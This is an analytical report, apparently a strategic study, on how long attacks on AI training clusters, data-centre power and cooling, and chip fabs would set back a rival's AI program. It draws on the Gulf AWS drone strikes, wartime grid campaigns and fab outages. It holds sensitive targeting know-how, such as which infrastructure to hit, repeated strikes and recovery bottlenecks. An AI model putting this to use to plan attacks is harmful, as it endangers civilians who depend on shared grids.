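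The attack on Osirak is a warning that a strike can make a government more determined to pursue the program that was attacked. Before an attack, most of a rival's AI chips may serve commercial customers. Afterward, its government might take over the surviving chips and give AI the kind of priority that Germany gave its bearing industry. If so, a forecast that counts the lost chips but assumes the rival's effort stays the same will overstate the setback. This seems more likely if the government had not yet made advanced AI a national goal, because a government that was already racing has less effort to add.

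The wartime estimates apply less well to AI programs, because combat was constantly destroying German weapons. Stopping fighter production, for example, would have halved the fighter force within months. Installed AI chips fail much more slowly, so a program that stopped receiving chips would keep nearly all its existing compute and lose little beyond the growth it had expected.

That growth is fast, however. A chip stock that grows 2.5× a year adds about 8% a month, close to the roughly 7% of its submarine fleet that Germany was adding each month in the EOU's table. If all deliveries stopped, such a program would have half its planned compute after about nine months. If the halt began at the fabs, chips already in the pipeline would continue to arrive and delay that point by a quarter or two.

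Under the EOU's rule, chips would count as durable goods, like submarines, which an attacker should destroy while they are in use. This makes sense if the attacker fears what the rival could do with its current chips in the next few months. If the danger is two years away, today's chips will by then be only 16% of the planned total, so production matters more. The planners in London knew roughly when the invasion would come, but a government worried about a rival's AI doesn't know when the danger will arrive.

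Growth also changes what counts as recovery. The bearing industry had recovered, for practical purposes, when it returned to its pre-raid output. But if an AI chip industry took a year to return to its pre-attack output, and would otherwise have grown 2.5× in that time, it would be making only 40% of what it had planned.

Chips also lose their value faster than nuclear material does. Any uranium that Iran may have hidden will be as useful for a bomb in ten years as it is now, and a bomb will still need the same amount. In the leading AI machines, performance per chip has been rising about 1.6× a year, so a chip that a government kept in a tunnel for three years would be about a quarter as fast as a new one.

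## Training clusters: losing installed chips

An attack on a training cluster removes compute that the rival is already using. It could destroy the AI chips and their servers, the network that links them, the building with its electrical and cooling equipment, and the connection to a power supply. These parts take very different amounts of time to replace. The owner can work on all of them at the same time, so recovery takes as long as the slowest replacement.

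### What the owner has to replace

The building usually takes longest to replace. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a major operator needs a median of roughly 22 months to get from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, before any delay from the war with Iran, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Individual projects vary widely. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months. The estimates leave out early planning and land permits, which a company rebuilding on its own land could partly skip.

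In a normal project the chips arrive last, so they rarely hold up construction, but in 2026 they are scarce. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), the main limit on new AI compute has shifted from electricity to chip production. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, has no spare capacity on the lines that AI chips need, and its chief executive does not expect supply to meet demand before 2027. A buyer could therefore wait a year or more at the back of the queue, or only weeks if it takes deliveries meant for someone else.

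| Part of the site | Likely replacement time in 2026 | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Weeks to months with priority, a year or more without | Whose orders the supplier fills first |
| Network equipment | Probably similar to the chips | Networking chips compete for the same wafers |
| Building, with its electrical and cooling equipment | About 24 months in the United States, 13 in a fast case | Permits, equipment and labor |
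| New power connection | Usually within the building time, but five years or more in parts of the UK | Whether the old connection survives and the local grid has room |

If the owner has to rebuild the whole site, the length of the delay depends on construction, because the owner can order chips while building. But the owner may be able to put replacement chips in another data center that is about to open, in which case the delay depends on how soon the chips arrive. Because chips are in short supply, some finished buildings are probably waiting for them.

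If instead the chips survived but the building didn't, their owner would still need space in another modern AI site, because older data centers can't run them without being rebuilt. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports that racks of AI chips draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each and that any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling.

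### How much compute one site holds

Each of the largest American sites holds only a small part of the country's compute. One runs the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors and draws an estimated 751 megawatts, according to Help Net Security. Epoch AI's estimates, given earlier, imply that the United States had roughly 9 to 12 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025. If the 471,000 processors are also H100 equivalents, that site holds about a twentieth of the total. Half of American AI compute would equal about ten sites of this size, but most sites are smaller, so the actual number would be much higher.

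Other countries have much less computing power than the United States and could lose a larger share of it at once. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that the major AI data centers publicly reported in Europe appear to have less computing power combined than one large American site. By Epoch AI's figures, China had perhaps 1.2 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025, so a cluster of half a million would have been a third or more of its stock. However, China may not have concentrated that many chips in one cluster.

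### Replacing the chips in a one-gigawatt site

Developers are now building sites of about one gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts. In December 2025 the Abilene site was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts. At that ratio, a gigawatt supports nearly 500,000 chips. Each has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100, so the site would hold about 1.25 million H100 equivalents. (A site with the same ratio of chips to power as the 751-megawatt one would hold about half as many.)

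World output has to be estimated too. If Epoch AI's total of about 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 grows 2.6× in 2026, the industry will add another 32 million:

share of a year's output ≈ 1.25 million ÷ 32 million ≈ 4%

That is about two weeks of world production. No owner could take all of it, because chips of different designs don't mix easily in one cluster and other buyers have contracts. If the owner received a quarter of world output, it would replace its losses in about two months. With a tenth, it would need nearly five months.

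So a buyer with first call on deliveries waits a few months instead of a year or more. Chipmakers can redirect production when they have a reason to. CNAS reports that in March 2026, after regulatory uncertainty stalled sales to China, Nvidia moved manufacturing capacity from its older H200 to its next generation of chips, for which American companies had already placed firm orders.

Giving the owner priority for replacement chips leaves fewer for other buyers. If those buyers are in the same country, the national stock is still short by 1.25 million chips. By the end of 2026 the United States might have 22 to 30 million H100 equivalents running, if its stock keeps pace with the world's. Losing one such site would then cut its compute by 4% to 6% and put its total stock about three weeks behind schedule, a lag that would shrink as new chips arrive. The developer using the site would lose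 a much larger share of its compute. If OpenAI's share of the world's running compute stayed at 10% to 15% through 2026, a gigawatt of modern chips would be roughly a fifth to two-fifths of what it uses.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

These replacement times assume that the owner can rebuild in peace. The best evidence of what happens otherwise comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing division. AWS groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites close enough to share work. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over.

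On March 1, 2026, objects struck a data center in one of AWS's three UAE zones and started a fire, and the fire department cut the power. AWS's main storage service kept working normally, as designed, according to the company's incident log. That evening, California time, a second UAE zone lost power, and the storage service began to fail across the region. The next day, AWS confirmed that drones were responsible. It reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Cooling systems also needed repair.

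The log lists more than 100 affected services in the UAE, including basic computing, databases, and AWS's services for training and running AI models. Kahn (2026) reported disruption to banking and payments. In neighboring Bahrain, the region still partly worked after one zone was damaged in March, but it went completely offline when a second zone failed in April.

Accounts of the strikes disagree about how many data centers were hit. Kahn wrote that drones or missiles struck three. AWS reported two direct hits in the UAE and a strike near one facility in Bahrain. Help Net Security attributes the Bahrain damage to debris from a downed drone. AWS doesn't mention debris, but falling debris could explain the near miss it reported. Either way, the first damage in Bahrain did not come from a direct hit.

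It is less clear whether drones hit the second UAE site directly. *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, on the Czech portal Centrum.cz, cites an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider. The document describes one direct hit with significant structural damage and one indirect hit with a smaller fire. AWS's public statement deserves more weight than a secondhand account of a leaked document, but the document may use a narrower definition of a direct hit. The safest reading is that drones hit at least one UAE site directly and either hit the other or came close enough to set it on fire.

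AWS's recovery estimates grew much longer. On March 2 it expected to need "at least a day" to restore the two UAE zones, and on April 30 it expected to need several months for both regions. On September 15 it said it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in Bahrain. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, AWS still had not marked either event as resolved in its log.

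The physical damage may have been small compared with the length of the outage. According to Centrum.cz, the internal document listed only 14 server racks out of service at the worst-hit site and another five affected. The count is early and partial, but it suggests that the condition of the building, power and cooling mattered more than server losses. The war also interrupted repairs. w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) describes a further disruption in late March, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive to bring in. Continued fighting therefore explains some of the eight months, and Amazon's reluctance to install new equipment within range of further drone attacks may explain some of the rest.

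Customers that had copies of their data and somewhere else to run their software recovered within hours or days, while repairing the buildings has taken most of a year. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem moved its systems to another region overnight and reported full service the next day. Most Bahrain customers had moved before the second zone failed.

Investment has also held up so far. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) found in October that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf had generally continued, despite renewed Iranian threats and a sharp rise in insurance costs. This is some evidence that a few strikes would not frighten investors away, although a campaign against a major power's largest clusters might.

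### Two accidental fires

Peacetime fires give an idea of how long recovery takes when repair crews are not under attack. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, shut down 709 public computer systems, although it directly damaged fewer than 100 of them. The government had restored only about a fifth after about a week, and the last ones took about three months. It moved some of the worst-affected systems to another center. It permanently lost 858 terabytes of civil servants' files because the storage system had no backup elsewhere.

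The fire at OVHcloud's site in Strasbourg, France, in March 2021 was more destructive. It burned down one of four data centers and damaged another, and the company cut power to the whole site. OVHcloud restarted equipment in the surviving buildings in stages over the following weeks. It builds its own servers, so it could offer customers new machines at other sites without waiting for an outside supplier. Some customers lost their data permanently because their backups were also in Strasbourg.

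Both operators restored most services within weeks or a few months by repairing what had survived and moving the rest. Planning and building a new data center would have taken much longer. The contrast with the Gulf suggests that repeated attacks and wartime conditions can add many months, but three cases with such different damage are not enough to estimate how many.

### Why cloud sites are imperfect evidence

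Some differences between a training cluster and an ordinary cloud site would slow the cluster's recovery, and others would speed it up. The main reason to expect a slower recovery is that replacement hardware is harder to get. Most cloud customers can run on ordinary servers, which are available in many places. A developer that loses half a million AI chips needs chips that the whole industry is competing for, in racks that few buildings can power and cool. It also needs many of those chips linked at one site or a few, whereas a bank can move its software to any region with spare servers.

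A training cluster should also be easier to restore than a cloud data center. A cloud operator has to restore thousands of customers' systems, many of which depend on one another, and some of the data may exist nowhere else. A training cluster has one main user and runs a few very large jobs. Apart from the hardware, nearly everything valuable on it is stored in files that the developer can copy elsewhere. The eight months in the Gulf are therefore a useful warning about repairing a building during a war, but a poor estimate of how long a developer would have to stop training.

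### Moving chips from customers to training

A developer doesn't have to wait for replacements if it has other chips. Most large developers also use chips to serve customers and can switch many of them to training. According to CNAS, the chip shortage already forces developers to choose among limiting how much customers use, raising prices, offering a lower-quality product, cutting research and training smaller models. Anthropic, for example, has tightened limits on its Claude models at peak hours. An attack would force the same choices overnight and on a much larger scale.

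Suppose a developer has 4 million H100 equivalents. It uses 1.25 million in a one-gigawatt cluster for a training run, 750,000 for experiments and 2 million to serve customers. It loses the cluster with 60 days of the run left and moves a million chips from customer service to training:

remaining time = 60 days × 1.25 million ÷ 1 million = 75 days

If moving the work takes two weeks, the model is about a month late. The developer doesn't have to wait for new chips, but it gives up half its capacity to serve customers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site with modern chips earns nearly $200 million a month. The million chips would use about 800 megawatts, so the developer gives up computing time worth about $1.6 billion a month, or around $4 billion over the 75 days. A company might balk at that if the run had little commercial value, but a government that considered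 the run vital would probably pay.

The result depends on how many of the chips the developer can link. It may serve users from dozens of sites near them, and some of its chips may be specialized for inference. If only half the million chips can be joined by fast links, the remaining work takes 150 days instead of 75. Reinforcement learning is less sensitive to distance, because scattered sites can produce the model's attempts and send the results to a central cluster. A developer that relies heavily on it for training would lose less time.

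A company could also take chips from its experiments, though it would later have fewer new ideas for its next model. And it could keep old chips longer. CNAS notes that Meta, which could not get new servers fast enough, decided to extend the life of some older data centers. A single company could take all these measures even if its government never pooled chips across the country.

### What an interrupted run loses

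The example assumes that the developer can resume its run where it stopped, which requires a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's parameters and the other numbers the training software needs to continue. Developers save checkpoints regularly because chips often fail in large clusters. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

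If the software saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden loss of the cluster destroys at most an hour of training. Checkpoints are also small enough to copy quickly to another site. A common training method stores up to about 16 bytes for each parameter, so a model with 100 billion parameters has a checkpoint of up to about 1.6 terabytes. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second can send that in about two minutes, or about 20 minutes for a model ten times as large.

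Where the developer keeps its checkpoints therefore matters more than how often it makes them. Suppose the run in the example was due to last 90 days and the only checkpoints were in the destroyed building. The developer would have to repeat the first 30 days, and on a million chips the whole run would take about 112 days, instead of the 75 needed to finish from a surviving copy. Sending a copy to another site would have taken minutes and avoided those five extra weeks. The owners of the lost files in Daejeon, Strasbourg and the Gulf also failed to keep a copy elsewhere, but a frontier developer has more reason to do so, since one training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

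Even with good checkpoints, engineers restarting a training run have to divide the model among fewer chips, reconnect the training data and check that the run behaves as it did before. If the new chips are of another make, the engineers may also have to rewrite part of the software. This work could take days or weeks, depending on how well the developer had prepared.

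## Power supply and cooling: stopping chips without destroying them

An attack that cuts off a data center's electricity or cooling causes an interruption: the chips stop working but survive. The developer doesn't have to buy new ones. It can resume training from its last checkpoint when power and cooling are both back, or once it has moved the chips to a site that has both:

idle time = repair time or moving time, whichever is shorter

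Moving a large cluster is slow. Suppose a one-gigawatt site holds 500,000 chips in racks of 72, or about 7,000 racks. Moving and reinstalling 100 racks a day would take ten weeks. The owner would also need another building with a gigawatt of spare power and enough liquid cooling, which few owners have. Moving the chips probably makes sense only if repairs will take many months.

Once power returns, the program's compute stock is as large as it would have been without the outage, unlike that of a program that has lost its chips. The lost computing time matters less as the program grows. Suppose all its chips sit idle for three months while the stock keeps growing 2.5× a year. A milestone that depends only on the total amount of computing done, and was a year away when the power failed, slips by about 1.3 months, because by then the program has 2.5 times as much compute to make up the loss.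 A milestone two years away slips by about half a month. Researchers whose experiments build on one another may lose more, perhaps the full three months.

A very long outage is almost as bad as destruction, because by the time power returns, the idle chips would be only a small part of the stock the program had planned to have. A power shortage across a whole region could also idle the chips a program is about to receive, unless it can install them elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that if developers commit to fixed delivery dates, delays could leave chips in warehouses for lack of electricity.

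### How a large data center gets its power

Most electricity reaches a data center over the public grid. Transformers near the power plant raise the voltage to between 230 and 765 kilovolts for long-distance transmission, and transformers in substations lower it again for users, according to *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's auditor. Substations also contain switchgear, which connects and disconnects circuits. A large data center usually has its own substation.

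If the grid fails, batteries typically carry the load for a few minutes while diesel generators start, and the generators run for as long as they have fuel. An operator has less reason to buy full backup for a training cluster than for a bank's computers, because training can wait and resume from a saved checkpoint. The pumps, fans and water chillers that cool the chips use the same electricity, so a long power failure stops them too. Cooling can also fail while the power is on, in which case the operator can keep as many chips running as the remaining cooling allows.

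Some developers now generate electricity on site, often because a grid connection would take too long. A cluster with its own gas turbines can run through a regional blackout, so an attack on the grid might cut power to every home nearby without delaying the AI program. Interrupting the on-site supply would stop the cluster without affecting those homes.

On-site power often comes from many small machines. Noble reports in *5 year waits and rising costs* that 70% of the gas turbines sold in 2025 had a capacity below 100 megawatts, and that developers are building a growing share of AI data centers in steps of 20 to 40 megawatts. Losing one small unit would remove only a small part of such a site's power.

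But on-site power is not very reliable yet. When a training run starts or pauses, hundreds of thousands of chips change their power demand at once. Malik (2026), in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*, quotes an executive who says half the load of a gigawatt site can come and go every few seconds. Turbines have cracked under the strain, and some operators have had to replace batteries within weeks or months. One person who helps finance data centers told Malik that some run only about 80% of the time. At a site like that, an outage of a few days would barely stand out from the usual downtime.

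### How long buyers wait for new equipment

Manufacturers can't keep up with orders for electrical equipment, partly because of AI. *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) describes a Johns Hopkins University study which found that waits for transformers had risen from around six months to more than two years in roughly four years. The study forecasts a shortfall of nearly 15% by 2030 if demand is high, and attributes up to two-thirds of all the equipment shortages in its forecast to data centers.

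Published waits for large transformers range from one to four years. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives US averages of 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 for the units that raise the voltage at power plants. S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026) reports up to 40 months at Hitachi Energy, the largest manufacturer, and Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026) gives up to four years for some high-capacity units. A November 2026 survey of European grid operators, summarized by Chen Li in *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction*, found waits of more than 36 months for large units. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives shorter waits of over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 for the largest. Some of the spread comes from comparing averages with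 worst cases, and large units with very large ones.

Gas turbines take longer still. Noble puts the wait at more than five years for large ones and 18 to 36 months for smaller ones. The US Department of Energy (DOE) gives a worst case of seven years, up from two to three before the boom. Jaffe's *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (2026) reports that GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts on order by August and was scheduling deliveries for 2031. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) reports that Mitsubishi was signing contracts for 2031 to 2034. Siemens Energy seems to have a shorter queue. It told S&P Global in June that it was fully booked until fiscal 2028 and that slots for the following two years were filling quickly.

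Figures for cooling equipment are less complete. In 2024 and 2025, suppliers mostly quoted delivery times of about six months to a year for large chillers, which is only a rough guide to late 2026.

| Equipment | Published wait for a new order | Possible stopgap |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | One to three years, up to four for some | Spare, refurbished or borrowed units |
| Switchgear | About ten months on average in 2025 | Spares, or equipment from a delayed project |
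| Large gas turbines | Five years or more | Grid power, or several smaller units |
| Smaller gas turbines | 18 to 36 months | Rented generators |
| Large chillers | Roughly six months to a year | Rented chillers, or fewer chips running |

The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* cites a Wood Mackenzie forecast that turbine waits will start to fall by 2027 as new factories open. But a consultant at the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell told Reuters that new factories were unlikely to close the American gap in transformer supply within five years.

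### Emergency replacement

An outage could be shorter than the four-year wait for new equipment, because new customers spend most of that time queuing behind other buyers, and very little of it goes into building the machine. A buyer at the front of the queue could expect roughly the wait that was normal before the shortage, which was around six months for a transformer and two to three years for a large gas turbine. The wait may be shorter still if somebody already has a suitable unit.

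In December 2022, an attack on two substations in North Carolina left about 45,000 customers without power, according to GAO. The utility repaired or replaced enough equipment to restore service within about four days, even though buyers of new transformers already faced long waits.

Utilities keep spare transformers and have formed schemes to share them. Some also have trailer-mounted substations, although DOE officials told GAO that their transformers may differ significantly from the largest fixed ones. Other buyers refurbish old units while they wait for new ones, according to Reuters, or reserve factory slots before they have a project to use them. A reserved slot could instead be used to build a replacement for a damaged site.

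A borrowed transformer seldom matches the one it replaces exactly, because large transformers are usually custom-built. *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain* (Pereira, 2026) reports that manufacturers make only about 1.3 units of each design on average. The heaviest weigh up to 450 metric tons, so they are slow to move even when they fit.

A data center's owner could afford to pay extra to get replacement equipment quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that opening a 100-megawatt site three months late costs its owner about $178 million over the life of the site, and opening it a year late costs about $550 million. In 2023, GAO put the price of a large transformer at up to $10 million. At the revenue of nearly $200 million a month mentioned earlier, the site earns that much in a day and a half. Yury Dvorkin, who led the Johns Hopkins study, told Trapnell that utilities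 already have to outbid data center developers for equipment. After an attack that damaged many substations, the developers might well get their replacements first.

Governments can also move a buyer up the queue. Under the Defense Production Act, the American government can require companies to fill orders for national defense ahead of others. GAO found in 2023 that DOE had studied using the act to expand transformer production but had set no actionable objectives or deadlines. The act does not bind factories abroad, which supplied over 80% of the large transformers used in the United States in 2019.

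A national stockpile would help, but it's controversial. Officials and industry representatives told GAO that the lack of standard designs would hamper a federally owned reserve, and that creating one could worsen the shortage. RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* suggests considering reserves along with more standard designs, which would address the first objection. It also finds that on-site power needs much of the same scarce equipment as the grid, so developers can't avoid the wait by generating their own power.

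### Electricity systems in wartime

Power is harder to restore during a war than after a single incident, because repair crews are short of parts and the attacker may return. Iraq lost the largest share of its electricity in the shortest time. In 1990 it had about 9,300 megawatts of generating capacity and a peak demand of about 5,100, so it could have lost over 40% of its capacity without a shortage. But the US Air Force's survey of the 1991 war found that about 88% had become unavailable because plants were damaged or cut off from the grid.

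A medical team from Harvard visited about two months after the ceasefire and estimated that Iraq was generating between a fifth and a quarter as much electricity as before the war. Engineers took parts from some damaged plants to repair others, while sanctions restricted imports. Just before the American invasion in 2003, Iraq could produce about 4,400 megawatts, which was less than half its 1990 capacity but enough to meet most of its 1990 peak demand. An AI developer would care only whether the grid could meet its demand, even if much of the original capacity was never restored.

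In Serbia in 1999, NATO at first interrupted the power supply without doing much lasting damage. An attack in early May blacked out about 70% of the country, but engineers restored most of the power within about a day. NATO interrupted it again a few days later. In late May it began destroying equipment, and the power shortages lasted longer and Belgrade also ran short of water. Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, accepted terms on June 3. Historians disagree about how much the blackouts influenced his decision, since he was also losing Russian support and faced a possible ground invasion.

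Ukraine has the longest record of attacks on a power grid. Russia began a sustained campaign against its electricity system in October 2022. An attack that November disconnected all the nuclear plants under Ukrainian control and blacked out much of the country. Operators reconnected the plants within days, but rolling power cuts continued through the winter. By spring, supply covered demand again, and in April 2023 Ukraine resumed electricity exports.

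The next large campaign did more lasting harm. In the spring of 2024 Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what it needs on a cold winter day. In September the International Energy Agency estimated that Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its prewar capacity to occupation, damage and destruction, and could fall short by up to a third of peak demand the following winter. In January 2026, after further attacks, the government declared an emergency in the energy sector.

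Ukraine has kept much of its power grid working partly because it can make its own replacement transformers. S&P Global cites a reported loss of 7,000 transformers, most of them probably small. Hitachi Energy's chief executive said the country is good at repairing transformers and building new ones, and he saw little export business there. A country without a transformer industry would probably recover more slowly. Ukraine has also imported electricity from its neighbors, which an isolated grid could not do.

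### Why repeated attacks last

The effects of a single interruption usually fade because the system has spare capacity and engineers can concentrate on one set of repairs. Suppose a grid has 100 identical generating units and needs 80 to meet demand. If an attack disables ten and engineers can repair five a month, the other 90 can still meet demand, and the grid is back to normal in two months.

Now suppose the attacker disables ten more units every month. Repair crews could make up for a single attack, but they fix only five units a month, so the grid loses five units each month. Demand first exceeds supply after the fourth attack, and at the end of a year only 40 units work, enough for half of demand. If the attacks then stop, engineers need another eight months to repair enough units to meet demand.

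Real repair rates change during a campaign. They fall as engineers use up spare parts and have to order new equipment, and they can rise as workers learn and allies send help. Ukraine's recovery in early 2023 suggests a country can catch up if the attacks ease, even after a very bad winter. The lead times suggest that lost power plants are much harder to recover from than damage that spare parts can fix.

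A power shortage may also spare the AI program, because the government decides who gets the remaining power. Suppose a region has 10 gigawatts, one of which runs a training cluster, and an attack removes four. If everyone takes an equal cut, the cluster loses 40% of its power. If the government protects the cluster, it keeps its full gigawatt, and everyone else has to manage with five gigawatts instead of nine.

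A government in a large country could keep supplying power to one favored cluster for a long time. Chen Li reports a forecast that the United States will use 4,306 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2026, an average of about 490 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt cluster uses about 0.2% of that. As long as the surviving lines could carry power to the site, the country would have to lose nearly all its electricity before it could no longer supply the cluster.

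### Is power the milder target?

The argument for targeting power starts with reversibility. If an attacker only interrupts the supply, the chips, buildings and staff can all survive, and the attacker can later let the power return. The threat of another outage then gives the attacker bargaining power that it would lose by destroying the chips. In May 1999 NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, boasted that the alliance had its "finger on the light switch" in Yugoslavia. A government that feared a particular training run might want to pause it long enough to negotiate.

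However, most data centers share a grid with everyone else. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that when one American data center disconnected from its grid, lights flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago. A long blackout stops water pumps, heating and home medical equipment, and forces hospitals to rely on generators. After a blackout of about a day in August 2003, researchers estimated that roughly 90 more people than usual had died in New York City.

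In Iraq the harm was much greater. A survey published in 1992 estimated that the war and sanctions caused more than 46,900 additional deaths among children under five between January and August 1991. Nobody can say how many of those deaths the loss of electricity caused, but it shut down water and sewage treatment, and disease followed. A data center's chips would survive a loss of power, but the harm to people who depend on the same grid can't be reversed. That harm also matters under the law on targets that serve both civilians and the military.

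Attacks on electricity may also achieve little. In 1994 Thomas Griffith, an American air force officer, studied such campaigns from the Second World War to the Gulf War and found that they had seldom changed an enemy government's decisions. Armed forces used a small share of national electricity and had their own backup. A training cluster uses far more power than a headquarters, so his finding doesn't transfer directly. But a government could protect its leading AI project much as those governments protected their armies.

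An interruption that engineers can reverse in a day delays an AI program by about a day, so the attacker has to repeat it to cause a longer delay. Destroying equipment would make the outage last longer, but the attack would lose much of its reversibility. If a cluster runs on on-site generation, an attacker could stop it without blacking out a city, but a developer that lost large gas turbines and had no grid connection could wait years for new ones.

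## Chip fabs: losing future chips

Losing a fab deprives a rival of only future chips, so the setback depends on how long the fab takes to replace, how much other fabs can make in the meantime, and how far along the rival's build-up already is.

### Why a fab takes years to replace

A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up from its first wafers to full output. C. C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, gave these figures in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He was answering a question about new competitors, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but other evidence broadly supports his figures.

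*No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021) found that 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. Japan was fastest, at 584 days, and Taiwan averaged 654. American projects slowed from an average of 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. These figures exclude the time spent getting permits and reaching full output, and most of the fabs probably made simpler chips than today's leading-edge fabs do. Exyte, a construction company cited in Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*, estimates that construction takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Exyte attributes the difference to slow permits and to American crews not working around the clock.

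A fab's building goes up before most of its tools arrive. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* describes a plan that TSMC has filed but not committed to. TSMC would spend $8.6 billion on buildings between 2027 and 2029 and $14 billion on machinery and equipment, with about 65% of the equipment spending in 2030.

The table compares recent projects. Labels such as 5 nm and 3 nm refer to generations of manufacturing process, which the industry calls nodes. A smaller number means a newer node.

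| Project | Start of construction | Volume production | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Taiwan, 5 nm | January 2018 | First half of 2020 | A little over two years |
| TSMC, Japan, older nodes | April 2022 | December 2024 | Two years and eight months |
| TSMC, first Arizona fab, 4 nm | April 2021 | Late 2024 | About three and a half years |
| Rapidus, Japan, 2 nm | September 2023 | Planned for fiscal 2027 | About four years |
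| TSMC, Texas, 2 nm or newer (proposed) | 2027 | 2031 | About four years |
| Intel, Fab 62, Arizona | September 2021 | Planned for late 2028 | About seven years |

Intel's seven years are a poor guide to how fast anyone could build in an emergency, because the company left the finished building without production tools for some time. The last stage, from first tools to mass production, is more informative. Intel is allowing about two years for it, having begun installing tools in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. TSMC expects to be quicker at its second Arizona fab, where it has the advantage of copying a 3 nm process that already works in Taiwan. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, reports that tools would start moving in during the last quarter of 2026, and TSMC plans volume production for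 the third quarter of 2027.

A fab full of tools still can't make chips for sale. Engineers first have to qualify the process, which means running test wafers and adjusting the tools until the chips meet the specification every time. Customers then test samples for speed and reliability. After that, the engineers work on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A simple model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random:

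yield = e^(−A × D)

Here A is the area of a chip in square centimeters and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimeter. A large AI processor die covers about 8 square centimeters. If a new fab has 0.3 defects per square centimeter, only 9% of these dies work. Once engineers cut the defects to 0.1, 45% do. For a phone chip of 1 square centimeter, the same improvement raises the yield from 74% to 90%. Chipmakers can sell some imperfect AI processors with the faulty parts switched off, so the real difference is smaller. But a rebuilt fab would probably return to its old output of phone chips well before it did so for AI chips.

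All these times assume that a working process already exists. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new node, building the capacity and ramping it up takes five to seven years. A company that lost a fab but kept its engineers and records could skip the development. TSMC makes its newest node in Taiwan, close to its research staff, so a loss there might also delay the node after it.

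### Halted production

Fabs have often stopped production without being seriously damaged. In February 2021, a winter storm caused a power grid failure in Texas that shut down Samsung, NXP and Infineon fabs for several weeks and cost Samsung alone over $270 million, according to VerWey. The worst of the power cuts lasted days, but restarting took much longer because engineers had to recalibrate tools and inspect or scrap the wafers inside them. Samsung counted about 71,000 affected wafers, and Infineon did not expect to return to its previous output until June.

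TSMC recovered much faster from the Hualien earthquake of April 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years. It had more than 70% of its tools working within ten hours and all by the end of the third day. It scrapped some wafers and lost about NT$3 billion ($90 million), but expected to make up most of the missing output in the same quarter. Its fabs had kept their power and its EUV tools were undamaged.

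Losing the unfinished wafers can delay chips more than the shutdown itself. Suppose a fab takes four months to process a wafer and shuts for four weeks. Customers miss four weeks of output if the unfinished wafers survive, but about five months if engineers have to scrap them all and start again with blank wafers.

### Damaged fabs

Renesas, a Japanese company that makes chips for cars, has had to repair its Naka plant twice. The earthquake of March 11, 2011, stopped the whole plant. Carmakers and suppliers sent people to help, and up to 2,500 people a day worked on the repairs. Renesas began processing wafers again on June 1, less than three months after the earthquake, and could supply customers at the pre-earthquake rate by the end of September.

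The fire of March 19, 2021, did much less damage. It burned about 600 square meters, roughly 5% of one cleanroom floor, and ruined 23 tools. Renesas restarted production within a month, but output didn't recover until late June and shipments until July. A fire in a small part of the fab held back output for about three months because every wafer has to go through the full sequence of steps, and Renesas first had to replace the ruined tools.

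The Naka plant makes older chips, so replacing its tools was easier than it would be at a leading-edge fab. A company repairing a 3 nm fab might have to wait much longer for some machines, unless it could take tools meant for another site. But an AI chipmaker could expect at least as much help from its customers as Renesas received.

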